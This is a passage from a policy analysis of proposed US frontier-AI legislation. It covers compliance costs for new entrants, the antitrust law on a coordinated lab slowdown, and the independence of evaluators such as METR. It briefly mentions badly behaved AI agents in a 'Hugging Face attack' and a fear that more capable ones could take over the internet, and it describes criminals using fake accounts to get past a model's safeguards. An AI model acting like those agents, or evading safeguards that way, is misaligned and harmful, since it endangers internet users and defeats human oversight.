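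Preemption is the most telling of these because the companies have wanted it longest and it would probably be worth the most to them. They came close to getting it in July, when a bipartisan bill would have permanently displaced state duties on catastrophic risk. Trahan changed her position after the midterms, and the companies could not prevent it despite having larger lobbying budgets than ever. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs control the drafting, but it fits the weaker claim that they do well when legislators already need their support.

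Anthropic got some of what it wanted in the newer bills. SAFE would limit the pace of development, as Amodei had called for in September, and Schiff and SAFE's sponsors share his view that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Safety groups had also argued for such powers, so the agreement doesn't show that he persuaded anyone. The companies and investors that want no federal duties have done better so far, because Congress has passed none of these bills.

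## Whether compliance costs keep new companies out

Rules that the labs had no part in drafting could still protect them if smaller companies couldn't afford to comply. This is unlikely under most of the bills, because a new company would have to do little to comply until it was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A long wait for approval would be a bigger obstacle than the cost of complying, and a charter that every AI company had to obtain would probably be bigger still.

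### Why the same cost weighs more on a small company

Suppose audits, reports and safety staff cost every developer $10 million a year. Harrow, an imaginary developer with a yearly budget of $1 billion, would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance. Wick, an imaginary newcomer with a budget of $50 million, would spend 20 per cent. Wick's investors would have to put in more money or accept a fifth less research.

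Harrow might even support such a rule. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until a smaller one leaves the market. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first or drive them out of business. Rivals with higher costs sell less, so the large company can immediately raise its price or take their customers. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut rivals out and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

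The dominant firm can gain even if its own costs rise. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one large company competes with many small ones. The most it can add to its price without losing sales is:

price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ (rivals' supply elasticity × rivals' market share))

Suppose Harrow's rivals have 40 per cent of the market. Their supply elasticity is 2.5, meaning they offer 2.5 per cent more when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is 0.5, meaning customers buy 0.5 per cent less. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, lets Harrow charge $2 more, so Harrow gains if its own average cost rises by less than $2. If customers are more sensitive to price, with a demand elasticity of 2, Harrow can charge only $1 more.

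An audit fee doesn't fit this formula well. The fee is about the same whether Wick has a thousand customers or a million, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more. Paying it would give Wick no new reason to raise its price, and Harrow would gain only if the fee drove Wick out or stopped it from starting. Salop and Scheffman allow for that possibility, but Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. The critics' case against audits therefore depends on how large the fee is relative to a newcomer's budget.

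### What exemptions and delays do to the result

The FRONTIER Act would require an auditor only once a company had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, and earned more than $50 million in the same period. A $10 million cost would be 3 per cent of that annual spending, so the exemption would reduce the heaviest burden from 20 per cent of Wick's budget to 3 per cent of a much larger company's.

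The table assumes that each company spends its budget evenly through the year and meets the revenue test.

| Yearly AI budget | $10 million cost if the rule covers everyone | The same cost with the FRONTIER Act's exemption | Spending during a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None | $8.2 million |
| $333 million | 3% | None just below the line, 3% just above | $55 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | $164 million |
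| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | $1.6 billion |

A company of any size would spend 16 per cent of its annual budget during a 60-day wait, but the wait could be harder on Wick than on Harrow. Harrow could keep selling its previous model, while Wick might have nothing else to sell. If Wick had $25 million left, enough for six months, the wait would use up a third of it. Some of that spending would still be useful, since Wick's staff could start on the next model.

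A review also delays a new model's release when the model is worth most. If competitors match a model within four months of its completion, a 60-day review leaves its developer only two months of advantage. Harrow would lose as much of its lead as Wick would. A review that applied only to the most advanced models would even help companies with less advanced models catch up.

### Airlines and meatpackers

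Critics of licensing often cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress set up in 1938. That year there were 16 trunk airlines, which flew scheduled national and international routes, according to FindLaw (1998). *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, from Yesterday's Airlines, explains that the board controlled entry, fares, subsidies and mergers. The board refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service. Erick Erickson points out in Townhall that it never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

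Congress meant the Civil Aeronautics Board to protect a young industry, and the board could reject a safe airline because it thought there were already enough. Most of the AI bills would let officials refuse a model only on safety or security grounds. Jayapal's charter is closer to the airline system, because a company worth $1 billion would need Congress's approval, which Congress could withhold for any reason.

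The airline industry after 1978 is a more relevant comparison for a safety licence. That year Congress began to remove the controls on routes and fares, but a new airline still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that it could fly safely. New airlines started up despite this requirement, though deregulation did not ensure that they survived. People Express grew until it was flying jumbo jets, then ceased operations in 1986 under competitive pressure from the big carriers, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences*. Some of the old trunk airlines, including Braniff and Eastern, also failed.

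The comparison between airlines and AI is limited because inspectors can tell whether an airline maintains its engines, while tests of frontier models are often inconclusive. An official who has to decide on weak evidence has more room to favour a familiar company.

Malone News gives an older example from meatpacking. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they opposed only the proposal that they pay for it, and in the end they didn't have to. Malone News argues that the law then imposed federal requirements on their smaller competitors, but it gives no figures for how many closed. Who pays for inspection also matters for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would hire their own auditors, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, which could be cheaper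 for a new company if the government didn't charge for them.

### Medicines and medical devices

Approval can also help newcomers by reassuring their customers. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let a company sell a generic copy of an existing medicine without repeating the original clinical trials, if it showed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the copy had the same active ingredient and delivered it to the body in the same way. Generics rose from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 per cent now. Expiring patents and pressure from insurers contributed, but few patients or doctors would have trusted cheap pills from unknown manufacturers without the FDA's approval.

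Generic drugs get a short review because they copy drugs that regulators have already approved. A new frontier model does not copy one that officials have already tested, but a start-up that modifies an approved model is more like a generic manufacturer, and Congress could give it a similar short review.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Stern, found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 34 per cent longer for approval than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. Approval was faster once the agency had published objective guidelines. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could not afford the longer wait. If AI reviews worked the same way, the leading labs would wait longest and followers would benefit, but a small company with an original idea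 would suffer. Earlier studies of medicines found that the first company had the advantage, so the result depends on how the agency works.

### European privacy law

The best recent evidence that regulation can favour large technology companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites hire to sell advertising, host videos and measure traffic. They visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

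A week after enforcement began, sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors. They tended to keep the largest, especially those belonging to Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Three-quarters of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute the fall to anything but enforcement. Vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher.

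The recovery is harder to interpret than the fall. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so even after returning to the old level, they may have had fewer than they would have had without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have gone back to adding vendors when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on smaller products. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR caused about a third of them to leave. The number of new apps fell by half. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, according to the NBER research summary *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

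The app study is a poor guide to most of the frontier bills. The GDPR applies to a student's app as well as to Google, and even modest legal fees can exceed everything a small app earns, but the frontier bills mostly exempt companies that small. The study is a better guide to what Jayapal's charter might do.

The vendor study is more troubling, because an exemption might not prevent what it found. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites favoured large vendors partly to limit their own legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer Harrow, which has a published audit, to Wick, which is exempt and has none. Wick could pay for a voluntary audit if it could get one at a reasonable price. The GDPR also created business for vendors that help with privacy compliance, whose use by websites more than doubled, and AI auditors could see a similar increase.

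### What the rules would cost an AI developer

A company pays for paperwork and for any changes a rule requires to its product, and the changes can cost much more. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that quality rules account for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of steel in nuclear plants. The published figures for frontier AI mainly cover paperwork.

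In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for President Biden's reporting requirement, which applied to training runs above 10^26 operations. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that quarterly reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all "well-resourced", and to have no significant effect on small ones. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 each. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California estimate Rinehart also discusses, each company would spend roughly $33,500 a year. If only five companies had to report, each would spend about $100,000.

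The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said the official estimate was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Rinehart also asked three language models, whose guesses ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year, but these are not evidence of what a company would spend.

Officials have underestimated compliance costs before. When the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote its rules on companies' internal financial controls in 2003, it expected them to cost about $91,000 a company. A later survey of 217 mostly large companies found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year, 48 times as much. If the AI estimate were too low by the same factor, a developer would pay $1.6 million, still only about 1 per cent of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 operations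 costs.

Audits could cost far more than reports, and they take up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 the median public company worth up to $75 million paid its auditors 1.14 per cent of its revenue, compared with 0.13 per cent for the median company worth over $1 billion.

Nobody knows what a frontier AI audit would cost under the federal bills. One clue is Anthropic's reported $200 million-a-year contract with Accenture, which costs as much as 60 per cent of the budget of a company just above the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The contract probably covers much more than the yearly check of a safety framework that the bill requires. But if regulators came to expect every covered developer to buy something similar, the critics would be right that audits keep new companies out. The Under Secretary of Commerce could reduce the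 danger by tying the scope of an audit to the size of the company and the risks of its models.

The European estimates cover a different kind of duty. The AI Act requires a quality-management system for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that this system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher set-up cost is 3.3 per cent of a €10 million budget and 0.7 per cent of a €50 million one. The study came before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, so it doesn't measure what a frontier developer pays.

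Laws without a size threshold raise the total cost to the economy because they reach thousands of businesses. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart 2025) examines AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions so broad that it might cover even a spreadsheet. Rinehart, again with the help of language models, estimated that the bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade.

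#### California's first year

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Estimates of its cost are hard to find, but the work is mostly legal and administrative. JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises developers to form a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, compare their current practice with the law, and publish a framework. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years.

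As the law firm ZwillGen points out, California's law omits the annual outside audits and the shutdown capability that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required, so even a good record there would be little evidence of what audits cost. It is also too early to tell whether the law has discouraged new companies, because a company usually needs more than a year to raise money and train its first frontier model.

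Complying with a second state's law should add little cost. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and $500 million revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The RAISE Act also exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

#### Whether AI could do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including testing other models, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once automation had cut compliance costs below a set level. They think this would help start-ups in particular, since large companies can bear the costs more easily.

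The public would go without the rule until the trigger was met, even if a dangerous model arrived first. Automation also can't replace physical security at a data centre, and an auditor who relied on Harrow's model to evaluate that same model would not be very independent. Paperwork is the part of compliance most likely to get cheaper, but it was probably never the main obstacle for a company able to train a frontier model.

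### The barriers that exist without regulation

A new company needs computing power before it needs compliance staff. A training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the usual threshold, would cost about $1.4 billion under the same assumptions that put a run at the threshold at $140 million. Buying 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Renting them avoids that expense but may leave the company dependent on a cloud provider that sells its own models.

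Data and staff are expensive too. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. The same year, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. A bonus of that size would pay for ten years of compliance at $10 million a year.

These costs have not kept everyone out. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 model led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. But xAI had raised about $12 billion by then, so its success shows that a very rich newcomer can enter and is little evidence of whether one with $50 million could. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all led the ranking within the previous year. No company seems able to hold the lead for long, but those three were already established.

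Open-weight models are better evidence that the market is open to challenge. Erickson gave no source for the claim that Meta's models lag by four months, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A business that only wants to build a product can download one of these models and avoid the cost of training its own. Competition from free models also limits what Harrow can charge for models more than a few months old.

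The gap does not measure how easily a company could take the lead. Some open models catch up partly by training on the answers of closed ones, which works only while someone else is ahead. Meta can also fund its models with advertising revenue. A company that depended on selling its model might struggle to find customers if that model were four months behind the best.

The critics' argument is therefore weaker when a rule costs a few million dollars a year and applies only to companies spending hundreds of millions. It still applies to expensive rules, because if only a handful of companies can afford to compete, losing even one would matter.

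### Which bills could change who enters

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not change which companies enter the market, because their main costs apply to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The FRONTIER Act should also have little effect if audits cost about $10 million a year, but two faults could make it expensive for small companies. Under its unclear wording, a start-up might count as a frontier developer because it fine-tuned someone else's large model, and the act sets no limit on what an audit may come to include.

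The American AI Security Act would add a wait of up to 60 days before release. A well-funded challenger could plan for that, but a company with a single product and six months' money might not survive it. The MONITOR Act could be harder on newcomers, because nobody could release an advanced model without approval, and private auditors would have to finish their work first. If there were few auditors, the largest labs could book them months ahead.

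The SAFE AI Act's effect would depend on how CAISI used its powers. A safety standard that required costly changes to a model would burden Wick more than Harrow, but a pace limit that applied only to the leaders would help Wick catch up. The Sanders-Casar bill would stop all advanced development until the new department had written its rules, and a newcomer with no product would struggle to keep its investors during the suspension.

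Jayapal's charter would affect new companies' entry the most, because it has no minimum size. The $10 million compliance cost in the example would have been half of Wick's value when it was worth $20 million. Even if a company of that size could comply for $1 million, it would spend a twentieth of its value before making a sale.

The AI LEAD Act, a liability bill, would also apply to companies of any size. The cost of defeating even a weak lawsuit could deter a start-up that the FRONTIER Act would exempt from audits.

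## Whether a joint slowdown would break antitrust law

Even if safety rules leave room for newcomers, the leading labs could harm their customers by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. Such an agreement would probably break federal antitrust law unless Congress authorised it. But any lab may slow down on its own, and a regulator with the legal authority may order all of them to.

### What Amodei proposed

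In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using AI to build the next generation of models. The second was his fear that agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted AI to improve more slowly, without a halt to training.

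His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same ongoing access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the other labs.

In the second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a checkpoint. If a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it had met specified safety requirements before going further. The labs could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

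The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The newspaper doubts that anyone could verify a limit on self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles under the Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

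The second step raises the antitrust problem, as Amodei acknowledged. He wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions" and to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. But he thought regulating every American frontier lab would work best, because it would also bind unwilling labs. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

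### Supporters and opponents

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in an "AI OPEC", according to Hoffman (2026) in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

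In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the head of the company winning that race to have so much power over how fast the race goes. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, compares the plan with Meta's experiments in self-governance, which she thinks were mainly an attempt to forestall government scrutiny. In *Slippery slop*, she asks Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

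Others think Amodei asks for too little. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, an antitrust exemption for American labs would not be enough, because the slowdown would also need China's agreement.

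David Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead without asking permission, which is legally correct for a company acting alone. Anthropic has since taken two steps that did not need a waiver. It moved the start of its next training run from November to January. It also now waits 14 days before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

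*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out, though, that a lab that slows down alone risks losing business to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. Sacks told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, which is the kind of joint promise that antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

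### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which courts have long taken to mean unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements between separate companies. If Harrow, the imaginary developer, delays a model and Thorne, its closest rival, independently does the same, neither has broken section 1.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". These include price fixing, dividing up customers, and limits on output that serve no purpose except to reduce competition. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone paid more, and the companies can't defend the agreement by arguing that it did some good. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

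Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies may then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the challenger may reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

It isn't obvious which test a court would apply to a slowdown. Harrow and Thorne could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, so a slowdown would limit improvement but not the quantity sold. But the Justice Department challenged an agreement of this kind in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the question. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust.

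Most people would see a moral difference between the carmakers, who held back a safety improvement, and the labs, which would be holding back a possible danger, but that difference helps the labs less in court. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception.

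The Court reasoned similarly in NCAA v. Alston (2021). College sports authorities defended limits on benefits for athletes partly by appealing to wider social aims, and the Court told them to take that argument to Congress.

The labs could still argue that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, so a common standard improves the product and makes people more willing to buy it. In United States v. Brown University (1993), a federal appeals court allowed universities to defend an agreement on student aid partly by arguing that it widened poorer students' choice of college. A judge might therefore weigh the benefits and harms of a narrow, temporary delay instead of condemning it outright, but a lab's lawyers could not safely promise that result.

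### The lawful routes

#### Asking the government for a rule

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against the trucking industry. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore jointly ask Congress to pass the SAFE Act, which would let officials limit how fast models gain capability.

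The labs could not safely agree to withhold new models until Congress passed a licensing law. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would mean better representation. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though its target was the city government and its cause was sympathetic.

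#### Obeying an order

If a statute or a valid agency order requires every lab to wait, the labs are obeying the law and have made no agreement. An official's encouragement does not give them the same protection. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep its price high, and argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court said that officials' approval could not protect the companies without authority from Congress.

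That decision is a serious problem for government mediation. If a Commerce Department official was present when Harrow and Thorne agreed on a delay, that would not make the agreement lawful, though it might make prosecution less likely. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September doesn't give them immunity either.

#### Setting a standard fairly

An industry body may write technical standards if competitors can't use it to shut others out. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. An AI standard that required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model would exclude open-weight models in much the same way, so the developers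 of those models would need a fair chance to object. An industry body can use a fair procedure to adopt a standard method for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, but a six-month halt on training new models would still restrict competition, even if it were adopted as a standard through the same procedure.

#### Asking the Justice Department first

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left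 companies with less to rely on. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

A letter or a guideline tells companies what federal officials intend to do. It doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing, although a court may find the officials' view persuasive.

#### Using or obtaining an exemption

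Only Congress can create an exemption, and two existing ones come fairly close to covering a joint slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that registered research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual triple. Harrow and Thorne could use it to study ways of controlling agents. But it generally doesn't cover a promise to stop research outside the venture, which a slowdown requires.

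Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the president sponsors for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Trump doesn't want an AI slowdown, but a president who did could try to use Section 708 without a new statute. The law is meant mainly to secure supplies, though, so it would be an odd basis for slowing production.

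### Three cases

#### Two labs share details of an attack

Harrow finds that criminals are using thousands of fake accounts to get past its model's safeguards. It sends Thorne the accounts' internet addresses and a description of the method. Sharing this information is almost certainly lawful. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as Mondaq's article explains.

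The labs could spoil this by sharing too much. If Harrow also told Thorne that it would postpone its October release until January, Thorne could postpone its own without giving Harrow an advantage. Harrow should therefore send the technical details but not its prices, release dates or training plans.

#### Two labs agree to delay a training run

In the riskiest of the three cases, Harrow and Thorne both plan to start training in January but agree to wait until July. Suppose the new models would have saved customers $200 million a month. The six-month delay would cost them $1.2 billion. A successful private lawsuit could triple this to $3.6 billion, and a court could make either lab pay all of it.

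The customers would find this hard to prove, because they would have to show when the models would have been ready and how much those models would have been worth. They would also need evidence of an agreement. Three chief executives praising a rival's essay would not be enough, since companies may hold the same opinion and act on it separately. A message from Harrow promising to wait if Thorne did would be much stronger evidence.

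One such antitrust suit, Buist v. Anthropic, has already been brought against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. It dates from 18 September, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). That was six days after Amodei's essay, so a slowdown had very little time to cost anyone money.

#### A regulator orders every lab to wait

Suppose Congress passes the SAFE Act, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then orders all frontier labs to wait until July. Harrow and Thorne could obey without risking liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and Wick, the newcomer, would also have to wait if the order covers it. The labs could challenge the order in court, but a customer could not sue them for complying.

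If the order ended in July and Harrow and Thorne privately agreed to wait until September, the extra two months would rest on their own agreement, and the second case would apply again. Congress should also make sure that CAISI sets the limit itself, because an order that simply adopted the labs' own limit might be lawful but leave customers little better off.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The bill mainly targets the distillation of American models by foreign labs. It would create two exemptions from antitrust law, according to Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

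The first would let companies share information in good faith solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. This would make the law clearer for the first case, which is probably lawful already.

The second goes further and would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if their only purpose was to reduce security risks and they gave written notice beforehand. For example, Harrow and Thorne could agree to hold back two finished models for three months while they repaired a dangerous hacking fault. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention any need to wait for approval. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

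The summary refers to deployment, not training. As summarized, the bill would not protect the agreement to postpone a training run from January to July. It might protect a promise not to use a finished model inside the company to develop its successor, if "deployment" includes internal use. Supporters of the bill say price fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

The words "exclusive purpose" help to prevent abuse, but they could also deter honest labs, since almost any delay changes a company's costs. If Harrow's finance director wrote that a joint delay would save the company $500 million, a plaintiff would use the message to argue that safety was not the only purpose.

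The bill also would not make anyone slow down. Thorne could refuse to join, or could join and leave after a week, and Wick could carry on as before. Under the critics' four conditions for a cartel, the bill would permit some limits on output but would not give the labs a way to punish cheating or keep out newcomers. Its endorsers include Google, a software trade association and several AI safety groups. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list that Schiff's office published. The cosponsors include Trahan and Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day.

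### Whether the labs need an exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose organising safety talks under a suitable structure instead, until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Mondaq's article advises companies holding such talks to define the subject narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out, continue to make their own decisions and check whether the arrangement would exclude anyone.

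Officials from both parties' administrations take a similar view. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security, and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.

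They are right about the first case. In the second, existing law is probably an obstacle, so anyone who opposes an exemption has to accept that the labs won't agree on a joint delay. Kanter would accept that readily, because he thinks each company can make its own product safe. Amodei thinks competition makes this too difficult. Even if he is right, Congress could choose a binding order instead of an exemption. An order would cover Meta, whose chief executive doesn't want to join, and officials would decide how long the delay lasted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the same question to a panel of contributors in November, so specialists have not settled it.

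The one advantage of an antitrust exemption over a government order is speed. If three labs discovered the same dangerous fault, they could agree within days to hold back their models, while an agency might need weeks to act. That is a reason to allow a short exemption in emergencies, perhaps 30 days, while officials decide whether to issue an order.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, so Amodei's September essay can't have prompted it. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law, so the inquiry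 is weak evidence that the commission considers pacing illegal.

The commission could still examine the essay, because it can act against an invitation to collude even if no competitor accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to tell a rival how the two companies could end a price war. Amodei also addressed his rivals in public, but he offered them no specific bargain and asked for the government's involvement before any agreement, which makes his essay much easier to defend.

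### Whether the evaluators are independent

Any slowdown needs someone to check it, and Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that regulation would rely on. Public records support some of these claims better than others.

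| Claim | Who makes it | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president | The American Conservative | Documented. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario. He joined Anthropic in 2025. |
| Open Philanthropy helps to fund METR | The American Conservative | Partly documented. It made a grant in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The magazine names no grant to METR itself. |
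| METR is intertwined with Anthropic's staff | Sacks | Documented for late 2023. Paul Christiano led the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent, while he was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. |
| Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round | Erickson, in Townhall | Wrong in part. Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Jaan Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one of the other investors. |
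| Anthropic and its associates directly control the evaluators | HotAir | Not documented. METR has been a separate non-profit since December 2023. |

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers need access to the models, but the credits are worth money and a lab could withdraw them. In 2024, METR also announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the conference organisation TED. A current list of METR's donors, with amounts, would settle most of the remaining dispute.

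The documented ties are personal and several years old, but they are close enough that METR should not be the only judge of whether Anthropic or its rivals may proceed. They don't show that METR has favoured Anthropic. A fair test of that would compare METR's findings on Anthropic with its findings on other labs, and with those of evaluators who have no such ties.

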